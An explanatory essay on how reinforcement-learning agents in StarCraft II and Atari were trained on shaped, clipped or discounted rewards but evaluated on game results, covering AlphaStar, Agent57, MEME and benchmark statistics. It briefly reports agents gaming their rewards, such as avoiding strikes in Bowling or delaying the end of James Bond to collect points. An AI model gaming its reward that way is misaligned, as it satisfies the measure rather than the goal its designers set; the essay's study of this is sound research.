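StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and require different strategies. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units. A player who loses all their buildings loses the game. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar became the first program to reach Grandmaster, the top league of the game's official online ranking, which players call the ladder.

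AlphaGo's self-play had rewarded only the result of the game. AlphaStar's training also rewarded it for following plans taken from human games and penalised it for departing from human play. Its rating on the ladder depended only on wins and losses against people.

### Why the game result was too weak a signal

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) uses a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount. The agent receives it only at the end of the game, after about ten minutes and thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10²⁶ possibilities.

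Besides the delay, a reward for winning can steer an agent away from strategies it has not yet learned to play well. An agent that fights well with ground units might do better in the long run with air units, but at first it would handle them badly and lose more games, so the reward would push it back to ground units. To discover the value of air units by chance, it would have to build them and then use them skilfully over thousands of steps. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes this as a vicious circle, in which a sound strategy looks less and less effective because the agent has stopped practising it.

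Many StarCraft strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that trains only against its current self can keep winning more games while forgetting how to beat its older versions.

### What AlphaStar trained on

Training began with imitation. For each race, a network learned to predict human players' actions, first from 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players and then from 16,000 games won by much stronger ones. From each recording, the researchers extracted a summary of the player's strategy, called z, which contains the build order (the first 20 buildings and units, in sequence) and a list of the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared during the game. Because the network received z as an input, it could play many strategies.

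Reinforcement learning then started from the imitating network. Its training objective was a weighted sum of several parts:

- The game result, from −1 to +1.
- Pseudo-rewards for following a z sampled at random from human games. One kind compares build orders and the other compares the lists of units and upgrades.
- A penalty that grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from those of the imitating network. The measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal.
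- A standard entropy term, which discourages the agent from putting nearly all its probability on one action.
- The prediction errors of the value functions, which estimate future reward.

The build-order pseudo-reward uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into another. As an illustration with six items instead of 20, suppose the human order is

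Pylon, Gateway, Assimilator, Cybernetics Core, Stalker, Sentry

and AlphaStar builds

Pylon, Gateway, Gateway, Assimilator, Cybernetics Core, Stalker.

AlphaStar has inserted a second Gateway and left out the Sentry, so the distance is 2. A position-by-position comparison would have counted four errors, although most of the plan is intact and just one step late. If the reward is 1 − distance/length (a simple choice, not necessarily the formula used to train AlphaStar), AlphaStar earns 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67, while a perfect copy would earn 1.

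If such a reward has a weight of 0.5, a perfect copy adds 0.5 to the return, as much as raising the probability of winning by 25 percentage points. Training would then favor a perfect copy that wins 60% of games over an entirely different plan that wins 80%. Unlike potential-based shaping, this reward changes which policy is best. The distortion in AlphaStar is smaller than it would be with a permanent bonus, because each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of only 25%.

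For the list of units and upgrades, the pseudo-reward uses the Hamming distance, which is the number of entries that differ. If the human player built Carriers and AlphaStar built Phoenixes instead, the entries for Carriers and Phoenixes both differ, so the distance is two.

Each reward has its own value function, so the estimate of the game result does not include points earned for copying a plan. The algorithm compares what happened after an action with what the value function predicted, and makes the action more likely if the outcome was better. Vinyals and colleagues also added an update called UPGO, which concentrates on stretches of play that went better than expected. UPGO raised the average win rate against a fixed set of opponents from 73% to 82%.

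During training, the value functions also received the opponent's observations as input. Without that information, the average win rate in the same kind of test fell from 82% to 22%. AlphaStar did not have access to the opponent's observations on the ladder, because it plays without the value functions.

### Main agents and exploiters

To deal with cycles of strategies, DeepMind trained a league of twelve agents at once, four for each race. Over 44 days they regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which ended with almost 900 players. The agents differed mainly in whom they played against:

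| Agents | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | 35% current main agents, 50% past players of all kinds, 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Beat everyone |
| 3 main exploiters | Main agents | Find weaknesses in the main agents |
| 6 league exploiters | Past players of all kinds | Find strategies that nobody in the league can beat |

When a main agent faces past players, the system favours those that beat it. If x is the agent's win rate against an opponent, that opponent's chance of selection is proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where a higher p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. For example, if the agent wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three opponents, they receive 7%, 36% and 57% of the games when p = 1. The agent's win rate in training is then about 36%, although its average over the three opponents, weighted equally,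 is 53%. A win rate from the league is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the system chose the opponents.

This is even more true of exploiters. A frozen copy of a main exploiter joins the league once the exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when a time limit runs out. The exploiter then starts again from the imitating network. It succeeds if it finds one trick that works against the main agents, even if every other player in the league could beat that trick. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws, without trying to become the best players.

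Within the league, Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. Around 3,000,000 of these cycles included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. A single rating cannot represent such cycles, so ratings are much less informative for exploiters than for main agents. The main exploiters' ratings fell during training, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the main agents had become harder to exploit.

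### The test on Battle.net

DeepMind entered only the main agents in the final test, one for each race. They played against people on the European server of Battle.net, the online platform of the game's developer, Blizzard. AlphaStar received no z in these games, so it chose its own strategy and received no reward for copying a human plan.

The researchers tested three versions and played 360 games in total. The imitating network played 30 games with each race and rated above 84% of ranked players. A version from day 27 of league training played 60 games per race and reached the top 0.5%. AlphaStar Final, from day 44, played 30 more per race:

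| Race | Rating | Share of ranked players below it | Wins in 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, and on average AlphaStar Final stood in the top 0.2% of about 90,000 ranked players.

The ratings use Blizzard's model, in which a player rated r beats one rated rᵢ with probability Φ((r − rᵢ)/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 568-point lead gives an 84% chance of winning. The researchers computed the rating for AlphaStar Final that made its 30 results most likely. They checked the method on 200 games by the professional player Dario "TLO" Wünsch and got 6,334, compared with his Battle.net average of 6,336.

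That check supports the formula, but 30 games leave a wide margin of error. Blizzard and professional players had advised that 60 games would determine a rating with an uncertainty below 50 points. Under the formula, the standard error is about 90 points after 60 games between equal players, and at least 130 after 30 games. The 95% interval for the Zerg agent's rating therefore runs from roughly 5,580 to 6,090. The lower end is still above 99.5% of ranked players, so the general claim holds, but the order of the three races is less certain.

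The human opponents were held out, since the league learned only from games between agents. But the recordings used for imitation came from the same ladder, so AlphaStar had learned from this population's play, though mostly from games by weaker players than those it met at the end. It also played only on maps it had trained on. Blizzard had changed the set of maps a few weeks earlier, and instead of retraining, DeepMind used the four of the seven current maps that were also in the old set. This was within the rules, since human players must also select at least four maps, but the result doesn't show how AlphaStar would have done on a new map.

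Match conditions had been disputed since December 2018, when an earlier version won all ten games against two professionals, Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. That version could see the whole visible map without moving a camera, had looser limits on its speed and played one race on one map. Wünsch was not playing his usual race. A prototype that used a camera then lost to Komincz. For the ladder test, DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. Wünsch approved these conditions as fair, though he was on the team and co-authored the paper.

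### What anonymity protected

AlphaStar played under anonymous account names. Its opponents had opted in to possible matches against it, as most players did, but did not know when they were playing it. Ladder ratings rest on the assumption that a player's chance of winning depends only on the two players' ratings. This is a reasonable approximation if people play AlphaStar as they would play any stranger. If they recognise it, they can try odd strategies to confuse it, or study recordings of its games and repeat whatever beat it last time. Its rating would then depend on how much its opponents knew about it, and would no longer be comparable with a human player's.

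Some players uncovered the secret, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. They noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, watched the recordings, and saw actions that would be extremely difficult for a person. The totals matched because DeepMind had been running one account per race in parallel.

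Vinyals and colleagues write that the day-27 version lost its anonymity after 50 games, and that they stopped its test while its rating was still rising. That version's published rating is therefore probably too low, although any opponents who recognised it in the last games may have moved the result in either direction. For AlphaStar Final, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts. It based their starting ratings on the earlier estimates but did not use those starting ratings in the final calculation. The interrupted test could therefore affect which opponents Battle.net supplied, but it did not directly change the final rating.

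Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the anonymous test did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Dave Churchill, a researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Scientific American that he thought AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. The ladder result can't show whether he is right, because an opponent who unknowingly plays AlphaStar once has little chance to look for such a strategy.

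### Removing human data and parts of the league

To find out which parts of training mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments with Protoss agents on a single map. They rated each agent only on games against 57 other agents, not against people. Of these 57, 17 had trained to follow particular strategies, such as building flying units early. The other 40 were early, weaker players from the full league, half main agents and half league exploiters.

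| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning started from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
| The same, with z and its pseudo-rewards | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0 and the game's "very easy" built-in bot is rated 418. The agent trained without human data ended up weaker than the "very easy" bot. Starting from imitation fixed most of this weakness, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points until the researchers also penalised the agent for drifting from human play. The pseudo-rewards and z together contributed 140 points. They were added last, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would help without the penalty, which like them keeps the agent close to human play.

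The paper's formula for converting these gaps to win rates differs from the one used in chess. It uses the natural exponential, so a 140-point lead corresponds to winning 59% of games. The paper also gives a normal approximation, which puts the figure at 64%, while the chess formula would put it at 69%. The agents rank in the same order under all three.

One of the two kinds of worst-case measure in the league experiments was an agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training. Agents that trained only by self-play were rated almost as high as agents that split their games between self-play and past players (1,519 versus 1,540), but their lowest win rate was much lower (46% versus 71%). A researcher who looked only at ratings would have found little reason to train against past players.

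The other measure, relative population performance, compares whole leagues. It is the expected result when two leagues play each other, each mixing its agents in the proportions that are hardest to exploit. With main agents alone it was 6%. Adding main exploiters raised it to 35%, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 62%. The main agents' ratings rose from 1,540 to 1,693 and then to 1,824. Part of that last gain may reflect familiarity with league exploiters, which made up 20 of the 57 test opponents, although those 20 came from a different training run. Human data was evaluated only by rating, so its effect on worst-case results remains unknown.

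The 17 agents with fixed strategies also served as a separate check on the full league, and the main agents did better against them as training went on. The paper's caption for this result describes the opposite, with a growing share of these agents beating the main agents, but the graph's label and the main text both indicate that the main agents improved.

A league of this kind does not guarantee varied play. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's method at Tencent with far less computing power, generating games about 1/73 as fast. Their main agent kept improving within the league, but in several attempts it settled on one of two early attacks after only days. They suspected too little exploration and added new kinds of exploiters. Some started from networks that each imitated a particular set of human strategies, and others continued the training of earlier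 exploiters.

Han and colleagues could not use the ladder, so they invited four expert players. Their agent, which played only Zerg, beat two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1, and two players from Master, the league below, 11–0 and 13–0. These opponents were also held out from training, and they could adapt over a series of games, which most of AlphaStar's opponents could not. But four players are too few to place an agent on the ladder, and the researchers did not claim a league for it.

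### AlphaStar Unplugged: one opponent for tuning, seven for the test

Testing an agent on the human ladder requires a game company's cooperation and hundreds of games played in real time. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) designed a test that is easier to run. It is for offline reinforcement learning, in which agents train only on recorded data, in this case 1.4 million human games.

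The game result is also a weak signal in this setting because it does not reflect the players' skill. The winner of a game between two beginners would lose to the loser of a game between two professionals, yet a reward for winning treats the beginner's moves as the better example. When the researchers trained an imitating agent with each game's result as an input and then asked it to play like a winner, its play did not change noticeably. Giving agents each player's ladder rating instead let the researchers request play at the highest level.

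During development, Mathieu and colleagues played agents against only the game's "very hard" built-in bot, mostly to tune settings and drop unpromising experiments. They then tested finished agents against that bot and six reference agents. The final test therefore includes a bot already used for selection, and only the six reference agents are new opponents.

The final results are an Elo rating and a number called robustness. The paper defines robustness as one minus the lowest win rate against any reference agent, but the reported numbers make sense only as the lowest win rate itself. AlphaStar Final, which won essentially every game, has a robustness of 100%, and the built-in bot has 3%. Under the printed definition, an agent that never lost would score 0%.

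| Agent | Win rate against the bot | Elo | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero Supervised with tree search | 95% | 1,578 | 50% |
| Emphatic Offline Actor-Critic | 97% | 1,563 | 43% |
| Offline Actor-Critic | 98% | 1,548 | 43% |
| Fine-tuned imitation | 95% | 1,485 | 36% |
| AlphaStar Final | 100% | 2,968 | 100% |

Win rate against the bot alone would have been a poor measure of these agents. It ranks Offline Actor-Critic first and does not distinguish MuZero Supervised from fine-tuned imitation, which are 93 Elo points apart in the full test. Once an agent beats an opponent in more than nine games out of ten, further games against that opponent give little information about how it will do against others. The full test has the same limit for stronger agents. If an agent wins every game, no finite Elo rating fits its results, so the 2,968 for AlphaStar Final mainly shows that these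 seven opponents were too weak to measure it.

The rules also allow researchers to play games to tune settings, but not to decide when to stop a training run. One version of Mathieu and colleagues' actor-critic method improved at first and then got worse. Stopping at the peak would have given a better agent, but finding the peak required playing the game, so they changed the method instead. The distinction is small, since tuning and stopping both use game results to choose between versions. Tuning can also mislead. The learning rate with the best win rate against the bot after a tenth of the usual training was no longer the best by the end.

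### Held-out bots in Brood War

An earlier study, *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft* (Gehring, Ju and colleagues, 2018), directly tested whether gains against familiar opponents carry over to others. The Facebook researchers used a bot for Brood War, the expansion to the first StarCraft game. The bot had 25 fixed build orders, and a network learned from wins and losses when to switch between them. The researchers trained it against dozens of community-written bots and held out two, versions of Locutus and McRave.

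They compared networks that received counts of only the enemy units currently in view ("visible" input) with networks that also received counts of units seen earlier ("memory" input). Some networks also had to predict the enemy's hidden units.

| Network | Training bots | Locutus | McRave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (build order never changes) | 79.3% | 38.7% | 55.6% |
| Visible | 87.8% | 63.5% | 70.6% |
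| Visible, with prediction task | 87.9% | 57.9% | 72.3% |
| Memory | 88.6% | 58.7% | 69.3% |
| Memory, with prediction task | 88.8% | 60.0% | 72.5% |

Every trained network beat the fixed build order by a wide margin against both held-out bots, Locutus and McRave. The improvement was even larger than against the training bots, perhaps because the fixed version had more room to improve. Memory added a further gain of about 0.9 percentage points against the training bots, but the networks with memory did slightly worse on average than the others against both held-out bots.

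That failure is weak evidence that memory helps only against familiar bots. The trained networks' standard deviations were at most 0.4 points on the training bots but between 2.7 and 7.7 points on the held-out ones, so a gain of 0.9 points could have gone undetected there. The two held-out bots were also not entirely unfamiliar, because the list of opponents contains other versions of both. Detecting so small a gain would have taken many more games, and the test would preferably have used opponents unrelated to the training bots.

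## Agent57: novelty rewards in training, raw Atari score as the test

The Arcade Learning Environment emulates the Atari 2600, a home games console from the late 1970s. It shows an agent the screen, accepts joystick moves and reports changes in the score. Researchers commonly compare agents on a standard set of 57 games, training a fresh copy of the agent on each. In March 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to score above a human baseline on all 57.

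AlphaStar was tested against human opponents it had never trained against. An Atari agent plays only against the game itself, and Agent57 was tested on the same games it had trained on, but with different scoring. In training, Agent57 received bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations, and points further in the future counted for less than immediate ones. The standard measure was the game's own score, with no bonuses and every point counted in full.

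### Clipped rewards

Atari agents had trained on altered scores from the start of deep reinforcement learning. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network (DQN) in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The network estimates from the screen how much future reward each joystick move will bring. They wanted the same settings to work on seven games whose scores differ widely in scale. Larger rewards cause larger parameter updates, so a learning rate that suits one game can be far too high for another. In training, they therefore counted every positive reward as +1 and every negative reward as −1, but they evaluated the agent on the unmodified games. They warned that this could hurt performance because the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

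With clipping, a single reward of 100 points counts as 1, while ten rewards of 1 point still add up to 10. Training therefore favours the ten small rewards, although they add only a tenth as much to the real score. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes an agent that learned to avoid strikes and spares in Bowling. Ten strikes in a row bring one reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, so an agent earns more in training by knocking down the pins one by one.

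*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) replaced reward clipping with Pop-Art, which rescales the values the network has to learn. A DQN-type agent could then train on the true rewards, and its overall performance stayed about the same. Clipping therefore seems to have done little harm on average, even though it could ruin play in a game like Bowling.

Agent57 doesn't clip rewards either. It compresses its value estimates with the function

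h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.001z,

which turns 10 into about 2.3 and 100 into about 9.2. Large totals no longer dominate the updates, but a larger total still has a larger value. Agent57 averaged 251 points in Bowling, where a perfect game is worth 300.

### Discounted rewards

Discounting creates a similar mismatch for late rewards. Agent57 chooses a move every four frames, or about 15 times a second, so 1,000 steps are a little over a minute of play. The fraction of a reward's value that remains depends heavily on the discount factor:

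| Discount factor | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.997 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

In the Atari game Skiing, the player skis downhill through a series of gates, and each missed gate adds a five-second penalty. The only reward comes at the end and is a negative number proportional to the total time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a final score of −4,000 that is 1,000 steps away counts as −0.17 now. If the agent delays the finish by another 500 steps, the score counts as only −0.001. Discounting therefore gives the agent an incentive to delay the finish, even though every extra second worsens the real score.

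In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of the discount factor on R2D2, an earlier DeepMind agent that adds a short-term memory to DQN and plays many copies of a game in parallel. With the usual discount factor of 0.997, two versions of R2D2 scored −14,576 and −10,784 in Skiing. With 0.9999, R2D2 scored −4,596 according to the paper's table, slightly below the human baseline of −4,337, although the text says it beat the baseline. Using 0.9999 for every game made training unstable and lowered the overall results.

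A higher discount factor brings training closer to the canonical measure, but that measure is also flawed. In James Bond, R2D2 with a fixed discount learned to clear the game and scored about 30,000. A version that could choose its discount learned to delay the end of the game and keep collecting points, and scored about 140,000. The second agent is far better by raw score, although it avoids finishing the game, much as the CoastRunners boat avoided finishing the race.

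Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that most agents optimise a different objective from the undiscounted score. He thinks this difference may be desirable, since it can act as "a form of test setting", but asks researchers to state the training and evaluation discounts explicitly. Agents may use different discounts in training, but all should be evaluated with the same one, which for Atari is normally 1.

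### How Agent57 rewards novelty

Long horizons don't help an agent that never finds a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, an agent may need hundreds of correct actions before it scores its first point. Never Give Up (NGU), the DeepMind agent that Agent57 extends, handles this with an intrinsic reward that combines two kinds of novelty.

Episodic novelty measures how different the current observation is from others in the same episode. NGU stores a short numerical description of each observation and compares the current one with its ten nearest neighbours in that memory. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, give the formula as

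r_episodic = 1 / (√(sum of the ten similarities) + c),

where c is a small constant. Each similarity is 1 for an identical observation and falls towards 0 with distance. If all ten neighbours are identical to the current observation, the sum is 10 and the reward is about 0.32. If they are all at the typical distance, each similarity is about 0.0001 and the reward is about 32, leaving out the small constants. The memory starts empty in every episode, so the agent has a reason to revisit places it knows from earlier games and may need to pass through again.

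The comparison would be useless if every change on the screen counted as novelty. DeepMind's blog post *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent in a busy city, which could stand still and endlessly see new arrangements of pedestrians. To avoid this, NGU trains a network to predict which action the agent took between two observations, and uses that network's description of the screen for the comparison. The description favours things the agent can control. This also defends against the "noisy TV", whose random images do not depend on the agent's actions.

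Lifelong novelty, α, measures how unfamiliar an observation is over the whole of training. One network has random parameters that never change, and another learns to predict its outputs. The prediction error tends to be large for observations that the agent has seldom seen, and shrinks as they become familiar. The total intrinsic reward is

r_intrinsic = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5).

A rarely seen place can therefore earn up to five times the episodic reward, while a familiar one still earns the episodic reward itself.

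### Thirty-two policies and a bandit

Agent57 learns 32 policies at once. Policy j has its own novelty weight β_j and discount factor γ_j, and its reward at each step is

r_j = r_extrinsic + β_j × r_intrinsic.

The novelty weights range from 0 to 0.3. The policy with a weight of 0 has a discount factor of 0.9999, and the policy with a weight of 0.3 has a discount factor of 0.99. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues pair them this way because novelty rewards come at almost every step, whereas points may be rare and delayed. The first eight policies all have novelty weights below 0.002 and differ mainly in their discount factors, so Agent57 can adjust its time horizon to a game without much change in how heavily it weights novelty.

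In NGU, one network had to estimate the combined value for every policy. Agent57 splits the estimate into

Q = Q_extrinsic + β_j × Q_intrinsic,

with one network for each part. Each network trains only on its own reward, but the agent chooses the move with the highest total Q. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues prove that, with exact values, this is equivalent to learning from the combined reward. If P stands for averaging over what happens next, adding the two updates gives

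(r_e + γPQ_e) + β(r_i + γPQ_i) = (r_e + βr_i) + γP(Q_e + βQ_i),

which is the ordinary update for the combined reward. The split makes the values easier to learn, but it does not remove novelty from the training objective.

NGU spent equal time on all its policies, even when some had become useless for the game. Agent57 instead chooses policies with a bandit algorithm, which learns how good each option is by trying it. Each of the 256 actors (processes that play the game to collect data) has its own bandit, which picks one policy for each episode. Half the time it picks at random. Otherwise it favours policies with high average scores over the last 160 episodes, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

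The bandit chooses among policies by their undiscounted extrinsic return, which is the raw game score, so the evaluation measure also guides training. Like AlphaGo Zero's 400-game gate, the bandit changes which data the network learns from next. In a game where seeking novelty lowers the score, policies with large novelty bonuses get fewer episodes, which prevents them from dominating training.

The evaluation bandit chose different policies in different games. In Skiing, it soon settled on a high discount factor. In Gravitar and Beam Rider, it moved from exploratory policies to ones that put more weight on points. In Hero, it generally chose a large novelty weight and a low discount factor throughout, so the policy that scored best was trained on a reward very different from the game score.

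### The coin that ends the episode

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a test called "random coin", in which novelty and score conflict completely. An agent and a coin start at random positions in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares. Stepping on the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts at most 200 steps. Walking straight to the coin is the best policy for the score, but if the novelty bonus is large enough, the agent earns the most training reward by avoiding the coin and visiting the other squares, which scores zero.

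Suppose each new square earned an intrinsic reward of 1, with a novelty weight of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.99. Two hundred steps through new squares would then be worth about 26, while the coin would be worth at most 1. An agent that learned to maximize this training reward perfectly would fail by the canonical measure.

A family of policies should prevent this problem, since the policy with β = 0 gets no novelty reward for avoiding the coin. But with NGU's single network, even that policy had trouble finding the coin as the largest novelty weight increased, because the network had to represent very different values for different policies. With separate networks, the β = 0 policy kept finding the coin over a much wider range of weights.

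The same conflict occurs in the Atari game Surround, where trapping the opponent's snake earns a point but returns the player to the starting position. NGU scored −9.3, hardly better than random play at −10, while Agent57 scored 9.5, near the maximum of 10. In the coin room, the conflict arises because taking the coin ends the episode. If play continued, both kinds of policy could take the coin first and then explore.

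### What the evaluator kept apart

During training, a separate evaluator process played the game with recent copies of the network's parameters. Its games never entered the replay buffer, the stored experience the network learns from, so they could not directly change the parameters. DeepMind recorded undiscounted scores, smoothed them over 50 episodes and averaged them over six independent training runs for each game.

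The evaluator also used its own bandit to choose among the 32 policies. It alternated between two modes every five episodes. In the first, the bandit tried policies and learned from their scores. In the second, the evaluator played the policy with the best average so far. The evaluator's games therefore helped determine which policy was selected, but DeepMind reported only the scores from the second mode.

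The final scores are less well safeguarded, because DeepMind reported the highest averaged score reached at any time during training on each game. This inflates the results, just as keeping the luckiest checkpoint does. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend instead reporting the average score over 100 consecutive training episodes at fixed points, such as after 50 million and 200 million frames.

DeepMind tested Agent57 on the same games it was trained on, under largely the same playing conditions. Without added randomness, an Atari game responds identically to the same sequence of moves, so an agent could in principle memorise a good sequence. DeepMind guarded against this only by starting each game with a random number of idle steps, up to 30. It did not use "sticky actions", a common safeguard in which the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous move instead of carrying out the new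 one.

### A margin of 134 points in Skiing

To compare games with different scoring systems, researchers use the human-normalised score,

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

Random play therefore gets 0% and the human baseline gets 100%. Agent57 passed the baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing, the last of the 57. It scored −4,202.6 there, against −4,336.9 for the human and −17,098.1 for random play. This gives

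(−4,202.6 + 17,098.1) / (−4,336.9 + 17,098.1) = 12,895.5 / 12,761.2 ≈ 101%.

At Skiing, Agent57's average score is 134 points above the human score, but the reported spread of its scores is 608 points. If that spread is the standard deviation across the six runs, the standard error of the average is about 248 points, nearly twice the margin. A 95% confidence interval for the normalised score would run from about 96% to 106%, without adjusting for the choice of the highest point in training. The data therefore don't establish that Agent57 is better than the human baseline at Skiing. The Private Eye result is also uncertain, since Agent57 averaged 79,716 with a spread of 29,515, against a human score of 69,571.

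The Skiing result is still a large achievement. The best possible score is −3,272, which is only 108% on the normalised scale, so the human baseline is close to perfect. MuZero, DeepMind's planning program, scored −29,968, much worse than random play. But the claim that Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games depends on a margin in Skiing that could easily be noise.

Agent57's Skiing score is also weak evidence that novelty rewards help. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave R2D2 a bandit that chose only between discounts, with no novelty reward, and it scored −3,851 in Skiing, better than Agent57. This version beat the human baseline on 54 games, missing it only on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, which all require a lot of exploration. It scored 0 in Pitfall!, where Agent57 scored 18,756. Agent57 also has separate value networks, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate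 the effect of novelty rewards, but it suggests that they were decisive in a few games and unnecessary in most.

### The average decides the winner

The score of each game is independent of how DeepMind trained its agents, because the games' original programmers wrote the scoring rules. The method for combining 57 scores was a choice by researchers, and it changes which agent comes first:

| Human-normalised result | Agent57 | R2D2 with bandit | NGU | MuZero |
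|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,462% | 3,422% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,358% | 1,360% | 2,382% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 96.9% | 95.1% | 89.9% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 93% | 64% | 0.03% |
| Games above human baseline | 57 | 54 | 51 | 51 |

The capped mean counts any score above 100% as 100% and any score below 0% as 0%, and averages the results over the games, so an enormous score in one game can't make up for failure in another. Agent57 has the highest capped mean, while MuZero has the highest plain mean and median.

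A few games can dominate the plain mean. MuZero scored 27,469% in Beam Rider and Agent57 about 1,812%. Averaged over 57 games, that difference accounts for 450 of the 896 percentage points by which MuZero leads. Agent57 benefits in the same way from James Bond, where delaying the end of the game greatly raises the score. Its score of about 49,600% there contributes 870 of the 4,766 percentage points in its mean.

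In their blog post, Puigdomènech and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary agents and 20 tasks. Agent A scores 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on eight, while agent B scores 150% on all 20. A has a higher mean (240% to 150%) and median (200% to 150%), but fails completely on eight tasks. The capped mean is 60% for A and 100% for B.

The capped mean is the better measure for DeepMind's stated aim of an agent that performs adequately on a wide range of tasks. It also depends less on Skiing than the count of games does. If Agent57's true Skiing score were 96%, the capped mean would fall only from 100% to 99.9%, while the count would fall to 56. But the capped mean excludes any improvement above the human baseline, so an agent that is barely better than the baseline in every game gets the same 100% as one that plays every game perfectly. It therefore leaves out real differences,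 such as MuZero's much higher scores in many games.

### How good was the human?

All these percentages depend on the reference player. Toromanoff and colleagues argue that the usual human baseline is far below what the best players can do. They found world records for 58 of the 61 Atari games they examined. On the same scale, the median record was about 4,400% and the mean about 99,300%. Agent57's median of 1,933% is less than half the median record, though the sets of games differ slightly.

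They also made a scale on which the world record is 100%. Rainbow, an agent that combines DQN with six improvements, had a median of about 200% on the usual scale, which suggests it was twice as good as a person in a typical game. On the record scale, its published scores had a median of only 4.2%. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) added further measures based on world records and also concluded that agents were far from superhuman.

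The record scale often compares games of different lengths. People set many records over several hours of play, while researchers commonly stop an agent's game after 30 minutes, as DeepMind did with Agent57. In easy games such as Atlantis, an agent may never lose, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore removed the time limit in their tests and stopped a game only if the agent went five minutes without a reward. This raised Rainbow's median from 2.61% to 2.83%, so the time limit explains little of the typical gap between the agent and the human records.

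Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accept that the baseline may underestimate human ability, and treat it as a standard of "reasonable performance". On that reading, Agent57's result supports the claim that it is broadly competent, but not that it plays better than the best people, or even that it plays most games near the limit of what is possible.

Some games also have a technical ceiling on scores. In Asterix, a fault in the emulator subtracts a million points when the score reaches a million, and Toromanoff and colleagues found similar behaviour in Video Pinball and Defender. A stronger agent can therefore finish with a lower score than a weaker one. Agent57 averaged 991,384 in Asterix and R2D2 averaged 999,404, but the difference may be unrelated to skill.

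### MEME: the same baseline with 200 times less play

Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the baseline on every game, which is 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Its successor, DeepMind's MEME, reached the same point in 390 million frames, or about 75 days. Kapturowski and colleagues kept the novelty rewards and the bandit, reduced the number of policies to 16 and changed how the network learns. For example, MEME trains all its policies on every recorded game, while Agent57 trained only the policy that had played that game.

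| | Agent57 | MEME |
|---|---|---|
| Training frames per game | 90 billion | 1 billion |
| Games above human baseline | 57 | 57 |
| Mean | 4,766% | 4,087% |
| Median | 1,933% | 1,185% |
| 25th percentile | 387% | 478% |
| 5th percentile | 116% | 119% |

MEME did slightly better than Agent57 on the hardest games and worse on average, with about a ninetieth of the training. Instead of using two fully separate networks, as Agent57 does, it estimates extrinsic and intrinsic values with one mostly shared network. In a further experiment, a single combined estimate worked about as well. Kapturowski and colleagues attribute this to their other changes, which had made training more stable. The separation that solved NGU's problem in the coin room therefore compensated for unstable learning, and a better learning method could largely replace it.

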